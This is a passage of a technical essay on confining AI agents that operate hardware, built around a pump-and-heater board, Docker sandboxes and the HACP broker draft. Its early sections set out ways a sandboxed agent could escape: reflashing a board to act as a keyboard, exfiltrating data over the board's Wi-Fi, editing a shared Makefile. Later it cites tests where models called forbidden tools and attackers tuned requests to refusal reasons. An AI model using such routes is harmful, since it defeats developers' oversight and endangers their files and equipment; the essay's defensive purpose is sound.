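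Security researchers have found this pattern in popular coding tools. In his commentary for SC Media, Karliner mentions seven case studies of sandbox escapes involving these tools, which his team presented at the Black Hat conference. In each, a restricted agent interacted with trusted software outside its sandbox, and the boundary between them failed. He concludes that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. For a firmware project, that includes at least the developer's editor, Git, the build tools and the flashing program.

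The optional plugins in es617's serial server belong in the same category, because the Python code a sandboxed agent writes for them runs outside the sandbox, in a process that already has access to the hardware. es617 advises users to review any agent-written code before loading it, and to allow plugins by name instead of enabling them all.

### Testing Docker's claim about one serial port

In the previous section's set-up, an agent in a virtual machine flashes a board through a relay. Docker claims that the agent can reach only the published port on the laptop, leaving a "minimal blast radius". The claim is right about direct connections, but going through the list again shows how much it depends on the board.

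The agent can replace the board's firmware through the relay, as Docker intends. If the board has native USB and its cable is plugged into the socket wired to the chip, the new firmware can make the board act as a keyboard on the laptop, outside the virtual machine. Docker's examples mostly use port names such as `/dev/ttyUSB0`, which Linux gives to separate converter chips, and a board connected through one of these can't become a keyboard. But Docker's sample build file targets the ESP32-S3, which has native USB.

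The radio is a more common problem. If a Wi-Fi board is attached, the agent could send a file through the serial port to firmware that forwards it over the board's own connection, bypassing the sandbox's proxy. Docker routes the sandbox's internet traffic through that proxy, which can block all but approved sites, and says that an agent trying to send firmware somewhere unexpected "simply can't". At 115,200 bits per second, a common serial speed, a megabyte takes about a minute and a half to transfer, so a small project's source code would get through quickly.

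The shared project folder is another way out. Docker suggests putting the long build and flash commands into a Makefile, a file of named shortcuts, inside the project. The agent can edit that file, and if the developer then types `make build` on the laptop, the agent's version runs under the developer's account. Docker also suggests keeping the agent's work on a separate branch and reviewing it before merging, which protects against this as long as the developer doesn't run anything from the agent's copy first.

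The relay's missing password could also let another machine on the Wi-Fi flash the board whenever the agent isn't connected. Espressif's relay program is modified from an example in pySerial, a Python library for serial ports. The original, Debian's *rfc2217_server.py*, includes a warning that it implements no security measures. The board is exposed if Espressif's version behaves the same way and the laptop's firewall allows the connection.

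Docker's description, "minimal", is therefore fair for a board with a separate USB chip, no network access and nothing dangerous attached, provided the relay accepts connections only from the sandbox and the developer reviews the agent's files before running them. It is too optimistic for an ESP32-S3 on home Wi-Fi with a pump attached.

### Permitted operations that combine into harm

An agent can also cause harm without gaining any new ability, using only the operations it was meant to have. Miller and Shapiro write of the excess authority in ordinary operating systems that "the flaws exploited are not bugs in the usual sense", because each system works as specified. An agent with very few tools can likewise cause harm while each tool works as specified.

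Suppose the agent can read the moisture sensor and run the pump for at most five seconds at a time. The sensor is in the soil above the tray, and water takes ten minutes to soak up to it. The agent reads "dry" and adds 150 ml. A minute later the sensor still reads "dry", so the agent adds another 150 ml. After five runs the pump has delivered 750 ml into a tray that holds 600 ml. The sensor and the pump worked correctly, and nobody attacked the system. A limit on single calls can't prevent this, because every call was within the limit.

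Splitting the work between agents can have the same effect. If two agents each have a daily allowance of 400 ml, both can keep to it and still put 800 ml into the tray. To prevent an overflow, the developer has to limit the total that goes into the tray.

Permissions can also combine to leak information. Bishop's model has a separate set of rules for information that moves without anyone gaining a right. Under one of these rules, "pass", a subject that can read from one place and write to another lets information flow from the first to the second. For example, an agent may be allowed to read the board's start-up log and to post bug reports on a public forum. If the firmware prints the Wi-Fi password in the log, as test versions sometimes do, an agent trying to be helpful could publish the password by attaching the full log to a bug report. A developer who reviewed the two permissions separately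 would probably approve both, because each is sensible on its own.

The reachability list catches such cases only if it includes the effects of repeating and combining permitted actions. "Run the pump for five seconds" should be listed as "add any amount of water, five seconds at a time", unless the developer can identify something that keeps a running total.

### Three grants for the pump board

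In this example, the pump board has its real pump reconnected, native USB, stored Wi-Fi credentials and no signed firmware. The developer could give an agent a shell under the developer's own account, or give it only the serial port, through a container or a relay that carries the reset signals. Or they could put the port behind a broker that offers two named operations, one to read the moisture and one to run the pump for up to five seconds.

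Shell access reaches nearly everything in the first pass. It starts with the serial port and the developer's files, credentials and internet connection, and the credentials give access to online accounts. Serial port access starts much narrower and widens more slowly. The first pass adds new firmware and the contents of the board's memory, the next adds the heater, unlimited pumping and the Wi-Fi network, and native USB finally adds access to the laptop. With the two named operations, the list stops growing once it includes repeated calls.

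| What the agent can finally reach | Shell on the laptop | Serial port only | Two named operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Any amount | Any amount | 150 ml per call; any amount over repeated calls unless the broker keeps a total |
| Heater | Yes | Yes | No |
| The board's firmware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other devices on the Wi-Fi | Yes, through the laptop or the board | Yes, through the board's radio | No |
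| The developer's files and credentials | Yes, immediately | Yes, if the laptop is unlocked and accepts the board as a keyboard | No |
| Effects that remain after the grant ends | Changed files, copied credentials, new firmware | New firmware | Water already pumped |

Changing the board changes the middle column most. A separate, fixed USB chip removes the keyboard route to the developer's files, and leaving out Wi-Fi removes the route to other devices. If the board accepts only signed firmware and the agent can't get anything signed, the agent can use only the commands that the existing firmware supports, and any time limit in that firmware applies again. The shell column hardly changes, because most of what the shell can reach doesn't depend on the board.

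The right-hand column is accurate only if the agent has no other way to reach the port, can't edit the broker's program or settings, and can't put anything but a number into the pump request. An agent that still has a shell under the developer's account has everything in the first column, however carefully the developer chose the two operations.

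## How a broker handles a request

The two named operations limit what the agent can do with the pump board only if the broker offering them works properly. The Hardware Agent Capability Protocol (*HACP*; Sun, 2026) describes such a broker in enough detail to check. It defines the messages that pass between an agent and a server, a host program that owns the hardware, decides on each request and keeps a record.

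HACP is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. The official listing has Sun's draft as an individual submission, with no working group or publication stream. Version 00 dates from May 2026 and has an expiry date of 2 November 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. HACP has one reference implementation, HEARTH. It is still a useful example because its six required methods cover the whole life of a request and its text is short enough that the gaps are easy to see.

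### From opening a session to the audit record

Suppose the developer runs an HACP server on the laptop, and the server holds the pump board's serial port. The developer has registered one tool that reads the moisture sensor and another that runs the pump for one to five seconds.

The agent starts by calling `session.open`. By default it connects through a Unix socket that only members of one group can open, and the server requires no other proof of identity. The server returns a session identifier. The agent then calls `tool.list`, which returns each tool's name, description, argument schema, timeout and risk level.

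Next, the agent submits a task, which consists of a stated intent and an ordered list of steps. Each step calls one tool:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "task.submit",
  "params": { "session_id": "s41",
    "task": {
      "intent": "Water the tray",
      "steps": [
        { "tool": "com.example.moisture.read", "args": {} },
        { "tool": "com.example.pump.run", "args": { "seconds": 5 } }
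      ],
      "constraints": { "max_duration_ms": 10000 } } } }
```

The server checks the tool name and arguments of every step before it runs any of them. If the agent had asked for 300 seconds, the server would have rejected the whole task, including the harmless moisture reading. This prevents a task from stopping halfway because of a mistake in a later step.

The server also compares each tool's risk level with the session's maximum, which is 2 unless the operator changes it. If the developer had registered a third tool that flashes firmware, at level 3, a request for it would produce this refusal:

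```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
  "error": { "code": -32003, "message": "Permission denied",
    "data": { "tool": "com.example.board.flash",
              "reason": "max_risk_level=2 < tool=3" } } }
```

A task that passes both checks gets an identifier and the status `QUEUED`. The server runs the steps in order, and a failed step ends the task unless the agent asked for it to continue. Meanwhile, the agent calls `task.get` for the status and result of each step. A status of `SUCCESS` means the tool finished without an error. It doesn't show that water reached the tray unless the tool measures that.

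A step can't use the result of an earlier one. In the request above, the pump runs whatever the moisture reading is. To water only dry soil, the agent has to read the sensor in one task and run the pump in another, or the developer has to build the condition into the pump tool. HACP also has no method for listing a session's tasks, so if the reply containing the task identifier gets lost, the agent can't find out whether the pump ran.

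The server must write an audit record for every accepted task, the start and end of each step, and the opening and closing of each session. Sun doesn't require a record of refused tasks, which seems a mistake, since refusals may be the first sign that an agent has gone beyond its job. *Agentao* sets a better rule, under which the record should include a permission decision for every attempted call.

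An experiment with a simulated excavator suggests how much such a log could miss. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026), automated attackers saw each decision and the reason for it, then adjusted their next request. With budgets of 64 and 256 attempts, they got through in all 16 campaigns against every version of the checking program except two. HACP's refusals can also include a reason, which helps an honest agent correct its request but also helps an attacker, whose failed attempts might not be logged.

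The suggested audit record also contains a hash of the arguments (a short fingerprint computed from them) instead of the arguments. Someone investigating a flood could find the pump's running time by hashing each possible value until one matched, but they couldn't recover the contents of a file that way.

### Risk levels and required protections

Sun defines four risk levels. The last column applies them to the pump board.

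| Level | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Reads only, with no side effects | Read the moisture sensor |
| 1 | Low | A local change that is easy to reverse | Change how often the server logs moisture |
| 2 | Medium | Physical actuation, or an effect on another process | Run the pump |
| 3 | High | Irreversible, destructive or safety-critical | Replace the firmware |

Every server must also fix its set of tools at start-up, so an agent can't install a new one through HACP. Any tool that accepts a file path must check it against a list of permitted locations, which would stop an agent from pointing the sensor log at the developer's source code. The server must reject new tasks when its queues are full, so an agent stuck in a loop can't queue pump runs endlessly. The default tools must not include a shell or anything equivalent, and an operator who adds one must mark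 it as level 3.

These rules are sensible and cover several of the escalation routes in the previous section. However, the risk cap does less than it appears to, because physical actuation is level 2 and so is the default maximum. A session can therefore run the pump and the heater unless someone has lowered its limit. An agent that the developer connected only to read the moisture sensor could flood the desk. A default of 0 would be safer, because the operator would then have to decide to allow actuation.

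The line between levels 2 and 3 is also hard to draw. Running a pump is physical actuation (level 2), but spilling water into a laptop is irreversible (level 3). Whoever registers the tool has to choose, and level 2 is more convenient because it works without further configuration.

Another weakness is that each tool has one risk level, regardless of what it controls. HACP's example is `gpio.set`, a level 2 tool that switches an output line on or off. Line 17 might be connected to a lamp on one board and a heater on another, but the risk check treats them the same. It also treats switching the heater off the same as switching it on. The developer can avoid this by registering a separate tool for each load and giving the heater a higher level. Limits on the arguments, covered in the next section, also help.

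Sun also reserves names for tools that are much broader than the pump tool, including `i2c.write`, which writes to chips on a shared bus, and `uart.write`, which writes to a serial port. With `uart.write`, the agent could send the pump board the same command that the pump tool sends, but with 300 in place of 5. The server would still hold the port, but the agent would in effect have a device-level grant, as with Mahpour's Arduino server. The draft doesn't assign these tools a risk level. An operator who read the definitions would probably choose 2, which is within the default cap.

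Even reads can have side effects. Some chips clear an alarm flag when a program reads it, so an `i2c.read` tool at level 0 could hide the alarm from other software.

A smaller problem is that HACP servers must ignore fields they don't recognise. This lets old and new versions work together, but it also means that if `max_duration_ms` is misspelled, the server ignores it and the task runs without the limit. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach for a program that checks commands to factory equipment. The program rejects unknown fields and any fallback it can't carry out, because otherwise a request for reduced speed would turn into the original command without warning.

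### Why cancelling a task may not stop the pump

An agent can call `task.cancel`, but cancellation in HACP is cooperative. The server signals the running step and waits for it to give up control. It must not kill a step that has begun a hardware transaction, such as a write to a chip, because an interrupted write can leave the chip half-configured or block the bus for other devices. Cooperative cancellation also means that a five-second pump run will probably continue to the end unless the tool's author wrote it to check for the signal.

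Cancelling a task can cause a flood. Suppose the developer offers the general `gpio.set` tool, and the agent submits a task with three steps that switch a pump on, take a reading and switch the pump off. If someone cancels the task during the reading, the last step never runs and the pump stays on. The same happens if the reading fails, because a failed step ends the task by default.

Closing the session wouldn't stop the pump, because it cancels the session's tasks but doesn't reset any outputs. By default, a server should close a session after 300 seconds of inactivity, but the tray would have overflowed long before then. The tool list has a `supports_rollback` field, which is true for `gpio.set` in Sun's example, but HACP defines no method for requesting a rollback and no rule for when one happens.

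A tool that switches the pump on and off within one step avoids most of this. For other machines, the safe way to stop depends on what they are doing. In the excavator study, Heydari Shahna and colleagues interrupted a simulated 30-tonne machine while it was swinging a full bucket. Freezing its target position pushed the swing motor to 102% of its nominal torque, and the arm swung back by as much as 24.9 degrees. A planned slowdown needed 74% of the torque and limited the swing back to 0.05 degrees. Someone therefore has to design the stop operation for each machine. For a person stopping the pump in an emergency, a switch that cuts its power is better than any HACP method.

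### When conditions change after the check

HACP's server checks a task when it arrives, but the task may then wait in a queue. This creates a weakness called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something a program has checked can stop being true before the program acts on it.

None of the required checks concern the tray. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) lists four conditions to evaluate before a physical action: whether the information about the world is reliable, whether the action is physically feasible, whether it satisfies the task's constraints, and whether someone could reconstruct the decision later. HACP's schemas, risk cap and audit log at least partly address the last two. HACP leaves the first two to whoever writes the tool. *ADF-EA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that use devices, similarly notes that a request can match its schema and still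 be inadmissible, for instance because the device isn't ready or the information about its state is old.

The problem is common in ordinary software tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks such as managing a calendar or a bank account. In 56 of them, an agent would read something and later act as though it hadn't changed. In one set of tests, the average time between the two calls was 1.70 seconds, because the model had to interpret the first result before making the second call. Combining both calls in a single tool reduced this to 0.07 seconds. For the pump board, that would mean one tool that reads the sensor and runs the pump only if the soil is dry.

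A survey of security work on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on the problem, including this one. With hardware, unlike in these tasks, the problem can occur without an attacker, since someone can top up the tray by hand while the agent's request is waiting.

Shortening the gap between the last check and the action still leaves time for the device's state to change. D'Agati and colleagues tested where that check has to happen, using the example of an agent that restarts a conveyor just after an operator has paused it. When the checking program relied on a copy of the conveyor's state, it always missed some pauses, which arrived between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command. Only a check inside the controller, in the same cycle that starts the action, closed the gap.

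They tried two such checks. In the first, the controller checked whether the line was currently running. In the second, the command included the version number of the state it was based on, and the controller rejected the command if that number had changed. Only the second check caught cases where an operator had paused and restarted the line in the meantime.

The pump board's firmware could do the same if the board had a water-level sensor. It would keep a counter that goes up whenever the level changes or the pump runs. Suppose the server reads that the tray is half full at version 12, then sends "run for five seconds if the version is still 12". If someone has added water since the reading, the counter is at 13 and the firmware rejects the command. The server can also safely resend a request when a reply is lost, because the repeat still carries version 12 and can't run the pump a second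 time, provided the counter survives a restart.

The cost is that the firmware will sometimes refuse a perfectly good request. If the counter goes up at random moments, at an average rate of λ times per second, and Δ seconds pass between reading the version and checking it, then

P(refusing a valid request) = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

Suppose Δ is 0.1 seconds. If the counter went up with every small change in any reading, ten times a second, it would block 63% of valid requests. If it went up only when the tray became too full for another run, perhaps once an hour, it would block about 0.003%. In the experiments, likewise, a version number covering the whole factory cell in the worst case blocked every valid command while unrelated readings were changing, and narrower version numbers avoided this.

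The formula also gives a rough estimate of the risk that a task in HACP's queue will be out of date when it runs. If something relevant to the tray changes once an hour on average, the risk is 0.06% after a two-second wait and 15% after ten minutes.

D'Agati and colleagues used software controllers, and they don't claim that their method makes a machine physically safe. The method checks only the conditions that someone has declared. However, an operator can attach mandatory conditions to each type of action, and the agent can't remove them.

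Permissions can also change while a task waits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a counter that increases whenever anyone's effective authority changes, so the program enforcing the rules can reject a queued approval with an old number. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) recommends checking permissions again immediately before each sensitive effect and putting every route to that effect behind the same check. HACP forbids a session to execute a tool above the session's maximum, which may imply a second check, but Sun describes a check only at submission.

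In the excavator study, when the operator closed a site after approving a job but before the machine started, a program that didn't check permission again let the excavator dump its full load there. Checking again at the start prevented this, but if the site closed after the machine had started, up to 1.23 cubic metres still landed there. Checking every 10 milliseconds reduced the maximum to 0.33 cubic metres, and to zero if the site closed before dumping began. A real machine might do somewhat worse, because the simulation paused while the program calculated how to stop, which typically took 0.14 seconds.

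Limiting the pump to short runs provides much of the same protection. If the developer withdraws permission just after a five-second run starts, the pump delivers at most 150 ml more water.

### The broker as a target

One objection is that the broker becomes the main target for attackers. It holds the device, runs for long periods, and accepts messages from an agent that may be following a stranger's instructions. Two flaws in Linux programs that manage hardware for other software show both that this danger is real and what limits it.

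The first was in usbmuxd, which handles USB connections to iPhones. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66004*, any local user could make it create or delete files outside its own folder. But usbmuxd ran under its own low-privilege account, so the flaw didn't directly give an attacker control of the computer. The second involved udisks, which manages disks and can act with full administrator rights. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6019* explains that a local user could make it process a malicious disk image and so take over the computer.

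An HACP server should therefore have its own account, with access to the pump board's port and little else. Sun recommends this, along with system-call filtering, in which the operating system blocks requests that a program doesn't need to make. Once the pump server has opened the serial port, its socket and its log, it doesn't need to start other programs or open the developer's files. A filter could block both, though the server might then have to restart whenever someone unplugged the board. Both measures are only recommendations, so a server could follow HACP while running as administrator with no filter.

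The usbmuxd flaw also shows a limit of HACP's path rule, which covers tools that accept a path. The attacker's text arrived in a record identifier field, and the program then used it in a file name. Someone applying the rule could easily overlook a field like that.

A separate account also prevents the agent from bypassing the broker. HEARTH can run without special privileges, so a developer might start it under their own account, where the agent may already have a shell. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that checks on tool calls can't confine a shell on their own because, once a command starts another process, the program doing the checking can no longer monitor or control that process. The operating system can, so it has to deny the agent access to the port while the broker decides which pump runs are acceptable.

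The server's configuration needs the same protection. Sun acknowledges that HACP can't help against someone who can edit the configuration. Changing a single character moves the heater from level 3 to level 2, and because the server reads its tools at start-up, the change might go unnoticed until the next restart. NVIDIA recommends that an agent never be able to change such files, even with the user's approval.

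Another valid objection is that a broker only moves trust from one program to another. *Agentao* lists its own enforcement code among the things a user has to trust, and offers no formal proof that it is safe. The excavator's checks depend on more components, including the sensors, the clock and the program that generates the motion.

The broker is much easier to check than the model. A developer can test in a few minutes whether the pump tool rejects 0, 6 and 300 seconds, but nobody can test the model on every document an agent might read. This advantage lasts only while the broker stays small. HACP's core has six methods, but every tool adds more code. HEARTH's server is also written in C, where a mistake in handling a message can let an attacker run their own code.

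A server for the pump board can leave out the file, bus and process tools. If it also has its own account and a strict filter, an attacker who took it over could run the pump for as long as the firmware allowed, but couldn't read the developer's files.

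## Designing operations and their limits

A broker can enforce only the limits that someone has given it, and an operation's definition determines what those limits can cover. The pump board's broker can limit water with one number if it offers "run the pump for this many seconds", but the broker's author has no obvious place to put that limit if the operation is "send these bytes".

### Four levels of operation

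A developer could define the same watering job at any of four levels:

| Level | Example request | What the agent can do | What the broker has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | Send `50 05` over the serial line | Use any command the firmware accepts | Little, unless it can decode the bytes |
| Named pin | Switch `water_pump` on | Turn one output on and off in any pattern | Whether that output may be on, and for how long |
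| Device function | Run the pump for 5 seconds | Add a known amount of water | Whether the tray has room for it |
| Goal | Keep moisture above 30% | Choose a target | When to water, how much, and when to give up |

Sending raw bytes is useful for exploring an unfamiliar device. A broker could decode the bytes and block dangerous commands, but its author would then need to know every command and might as well offer the useful ones as named operations.

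Letting an agent use only the outputs that the owner has named is safer than letting it choose any pin number. *Animus*, firmware that turns an ESP32 into an MCP server, restricts the agent in this way. Its developer, APUS227, warns that one made-up pin number could damage the board or leave a pump running all night. A timer also switches each output off after its own time limit, which is 5 seconds for the pump in the project's example. But APUS227 describes no limit on how soon the agent can switch the pump on again.

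A device function specifies an effect instead of an electrical state. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) presents a protocol for small devices built around such functions. The agent asks to set a lamp's brightness to 50 percent, and a broker on the host checks the request and translates it into a short message for the lamp. The checks add almost no time. On the same board, a round trip took 15.60 milliseconds with them and 15.59 milliseconds with a plain format that had no checks.

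At the goal level, the agent specifies what the hardware should achieve, and other software decides how. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) describes robots that work this way, using software written for the particular robot. For the pump board, the broker would run a small controller. When the moisture falls below 30%, the controller would pump for a few seconds, wait ten minutes for the water to reach the sensor, and read again. This prevents an agent from continuing to water before the sensor has registered the water already pumped.

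But the controller can fail too. If the sensor falls out of the soil, it keeps reading "dry", and the controller waters every ten minutes with no model monitoring it. The controller therefore needs a limit on total water and a rule to stop and report the problem if, say, two runs in a row don't change the reading. In *HoloAgent-0*, each robot skill reports its progress, how it failed and whether it can recover, because physical actions can fail partway and feedback can arrive late.

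Agents can also build higher-level operations out of lower ones. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for letting agents operate instruments, gives each device simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". In testing, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam move through a camera, and then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command. The script is effectively a new goal-level operation, and it may contain no limits of its own, so any limits have to apply to each command it sends.

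The device function is probably the best default for the pump board. Its effect is measured in millilitres, so a broker can compare it with the space in the tray. The controller for a goal-level operation can also use the function.

### Five kinds of permission

An agent that may read a moisture sensor shouldn't automatically be able to run the pump. Reading and ordinary actuation are the easiest permissions to separate, but many devices also need separate permissions for changing settings, replacing firmware and changing the permissions themselves. These last three operations can weaken the limits on everything else.

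Changing a setting can cause harm even though it doesn't move anything. If the agent recalibrates the moisture sensor so that wet soil reads as 20%, the controller that keeps moisture above 30% will water soil that is already soaked. Some settings are also hard to undo. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control*, note that a spectrum analyser's measurement range is easy to restore, while restoring the routes in an optical switch may take a special procedure to avoid disrupting live traffic.

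Replacing firmware can remove every limit the old firmware enforced. Changing permissions means editing the broker's rules, such as the 5-second maximum or the list of agents that may use the pump. An agent that can edit these rules can give itself the other four permissions.

Sun's four risk levels for HACP rank operations by how much harm they can do, so they don't make this separation. A firmware update and an irreversible chemical reaction both belong at level 3, but only the update can remove other limits. Matter, a standard for home devices, comes closer with privilege levels that separate operating a device from administering it.

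*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) shows how to let an agent make detailed choices without letting it set its own limits. The agents build radio links on a laboratory bench, and each writes a specification with the frequency, power and data rate. The system checks the specification against limits in a configuration the agent can't edit, then locks the specification before testing begins. The agent can submit a new one, but it can't make the test easier by going below the task's minimum standard.

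Yang's experiments suggest that models will call a forbidden operation if a prompt pushes them to. Five models had tools to set a lamp's brightness, set its label and reboot it. In tests designed to make them exceed their permissions, they called the reboot tool 138 times. Yang's broker rejected every call because the session had no permission to reboot, while the plain MCP schemas rejected none. The comparison is a little unfair to MCP, since a server's author could check permissions in code or leave the tool out. Still, the results show that telling a model which tools are forbidden isn't enough to stop it from calling them.

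### Kinds of limit

Once the operations are separate, each one needs its own limits. Most fall into eight kinds:

| Limit | Example on the pump board | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Range and unit | A run lasts 1 to 5 seconds | A request for 300 |
| Rate of change | The heater's target rises by at most 2°C a minute | Heating something too fast |
| Duration | The pump switches off after 5 seconds | A flood when the "off" command never comes |
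| Cumulative budget | Total water stays below what the tray can hold | A flood from many short runs |
| Required prior state | The tray is in place and its last level reading is recent | Pumping onto the desk |
| Exclusive use | One agent controls the pump at a time | Two agents filling the same space |
| Expiry | A request lapses after 10 seconds in a queue | Watering on old information |
| Safe behaviour when contact is lost | Pump and heater switch off | Equipment left running unattended |

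Range checks are the most common kind of limit. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes tools for electron microscopes and the sort of requests models send them, including a stage tilt of 95 degrees and a negative exposure time. The server accepts tilts between −80 and +80 degrees and exposures between 0.001 and 60 seconds. If a value falls outside its range, the error names the field and the limit so the agent can propose another value. All the reported tests ran on a simulator.

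They call the result "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety", which is fair because an exposure within the permitted range could still damage a delicate sample.

Units need more care than ranges. Yang includes the unit in each argument's definition, so the model can see that a lamp takes a percentage or a timer takes milliseconds. This should prevent some unit errors, but a range check catches the rest only if the wrong number is out of range. If an agent needs to deliver 5 ml of water and sends 5 to a tool that counts seconds, the pump runs for 5 seconds and the tray gets 150 ml. The pump tool could avoid this by accepting millilitres and having the broker calculate the running time.

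In Yang's tests, range and type checks rejected only 11% of calls after prompts for out-of-range values and 6% after prompts with confused units. Yang explains that the models usually corrected the value first. When told to set brightness to 200, for example, they mostly sent 100. The checks are still worth having for the calls that models don't correct.

Limits on the rate of change matter for machines that respond badly to sudden commands, which is one reason robots have speed limits. Limits on the number of commands can also protect hardware, because repeated commands can wear it out even when every one is legitimate. For this reason, Fastly, which runs a network of servers, built a prototype for MHS with a quota for each device. An agent that switched a relay once a second would make 100,000 switches in about 28 hours, which could be a cheap relay's entire rated life.

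An agent's exclusive hold on the pump should expire, or a crashed agent would lock everyone else out. The hold should also apply only to starting the pump, so that anyone can stop it. Sun includes an error code for hardware already in use, but doesn't specify how long one agent may keep the hardware.

Someone has to decide which state is safe when contact is lost. Animus switches outputs off when their time runs out, even if the Wi-Fi has dropped, and starts with all outputs off before it connects to the network. Switching off is right for a pump filling a tray, but it may be dangerous for a pump cooling a laser, where the safe response might be to switch the laser off first and keep the pump running.

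### Making repeated requests safe

If the confirmation of a pump run gets lost, resending the request can overflow the tray. Fastly compares this problem with online shopping, where a lost reply may lead a customer to buy something twice. A robot arm that repeats a move could break the material it is holding.

The simplest solution is to make a second copy of the request harmless. "Set the brightness to 50 percent" has the same result however many times it arrives, a property that programmers call idempotence. Yang's format can mark operations as idempotent to show which ones the agent program can safely resend. "Run the pump for 5 seconds" isn't idempotent, but if the board counts all the water it has pumped, the developer can change the request to "pump until the count reaches 450 ml". A second copy then has no effect, because the count is already at 450 ml.

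Where that isn't possible, the broker can detect the repeat. The agent program attaches a unique identifier to each request and uses the same one if it sends the request again. If the broker receives an identifier a second time, it returns the earlier result without pumping. The broker saves the identifier before it starts the pump, because if it saved it afterwards and crashed during the run, it would have no record of the request and would pump again when the request was resent.

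Identifiers don't help when the model itself retries. After a timeout, it may write a new call, which gets a new identifier and looks like a request for more water. The model therefore needs a way to check what happened to the first call. For long analyses, dos Reis and Dravid provide separate tools to start a job, check its status, get its result and stop it. A pump tool could work the same way, returning a run number immediately and later reporting that run 12 lasted 5 seconds.

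The agent program can also detect repeated tool calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that sends the model a reminder when it repeatedly calls the same tool with the same arguments. If the calls keep failing in the same way, the reminder suggests reconsidering the plan. This could help a stuck model, but it doesn't block the next call. Five identical pump requests over a week may be exactly what the plants need, so a limit on repeated watering has to depend on how much water is in the tray.

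### A running budget for the pump

At 30 ml per second, five permitted runs of 5 seconds put 750 ml into the 600 ml tray. To prevent an overflow, the broker has to estimate how much water is already in the tray.

Let V be the estimated volume in the tray, q the pump's flow, and d the rate at which water drains into the soil. Before each run, the broker subtracts what has drained since its last estimate, without letting the result fall below zero:

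V_before = max(0, V_last − d × time since last estimate)

A run that lasts t seconds then adds the flow times the duration:

V_after = V_before + q × t

If the pump always stopped on time, the broker could allow any run that kept V_after at or below 600 ml. But a stop command may arrive late, for instance because of a slow Wi-Fi connection. If the longest possible delay is 3 seconds, the pump could deliver another 30 × 3 = 90 ml, so the broker has to keep that much space free:

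V_before + 30t + 90 ≤ 600

t ≤ (600 − V_before) / 30 − 3

For an empty tray, this gives 20 − 3 = 17 seconds of pumping, or 510 ml.

| Water already in the tray | Longest run the budget allows |
|---|---|
| 0 ml | 17 seconds |
| 150 ml | 12 seconds |
| 300 ml | 7 seconds |
| 450 ml | 2 seconds |
| 510 ml or more | None |

The 5-second limit still applies, so an agent that repeatedly waters an empty tray without pausing gets three 5-second runs and one 2-second run. The broker then refuses further runs until some water has drained.

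The 90 ml allowance covers only one late stop. If all four runs stopped 3 seconds late and the broker recorded only the times the agent had requested, the tray would receive 29 seconds of water, or 870 ml. The broker therefore has to record how long the pump actually ran. If it can't measure this, it should count every run as 3 seconds longer than requested, which is the worst case. The agent would then get two runs of 5 seconds and one of 1 second, a total of 11 seconds instead of 17.

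Errors in the assumed drainage rate also build up. Suppose the broker subtracts 180 ml from its estimate every hour, but in cool weather only 90 ml drains. The tray starts at 510 ml. After an hour the broker estimates 330 ml and allows another 6 seconds of pumping. The tray actually held 420 ml, so the pumping fills it to the brim. An hour later the same error makes the tray overflow by 90 ml, even though the pump always stopped on time. The developer should use the slowest drainage they expect, or assume none and reset the estimate after checking the tray. A water-level sensor would be better than either.

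The same caution applies to the flow rate. If a new pump delivers up to 33 ml per second, 17 seconds of pumping and a 3-second delay can add 660 ml. Using 33 in the formula reduces the longest run to about 15 seconds. After a restart, a broker that hasn't saved its estimate should treat the tray as full until someone checks.

The water budget applies to the whole tray, so all agents have to share it. The broker should reserve the water for a run before the run starts. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could each pass the check and fill the same space in the tray.

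Yang's protocol includes a "dry run", which returns the predicted result of an operation without carrying it out. This could help agents plan within such a budget. An agent could learn that a 5-second run would bring the tray to 450 ml and leave 2 seconds for later, although another agent might use those 2 seconds first.

### How many operations to offer

Adding operations makes each one easier to limit, but it gives the model more to choose from and creates more work for whoever writes them. The best evidence on real devices comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave agents 64 tools for eight optical devices. Their 410 test tasks were variations on 30 basic ones, each with up to three actions. Four commercial models completed an average of 98.8% of the tasks.

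In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote control code for the same tasks, using either the manuals or the tools' source code. At best it succeeded on about a fifth of them, and scripts often failed because they called a function that didn't exist. The gap between writing code and using tools may be somewhat exaggerated, because a model that uses tools can read an error and try again, while each script seems to have had only one attempt.

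Among the failures of agents with tools, 89% involved the wrong tool. One agent had to set the start of a wavelength range but called the tool that sets its centre. Such confusion is unsurprising, since the spectrum analyser alone had 26 tools.

Studies of software tools suggest that similarity between tools affects how accurately a model chooses among them more than the number of tools does. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that the rate of correct choices fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. *ToolDreamer* (2025), however, found fairly steady results for two models between 10 and 128 tools, until the models reached limits on how many tools they could accept. But it added irrelevant tools at random, and few of those would resemble the correct one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies confusion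 between similar options as the main cause of declining accuracy.

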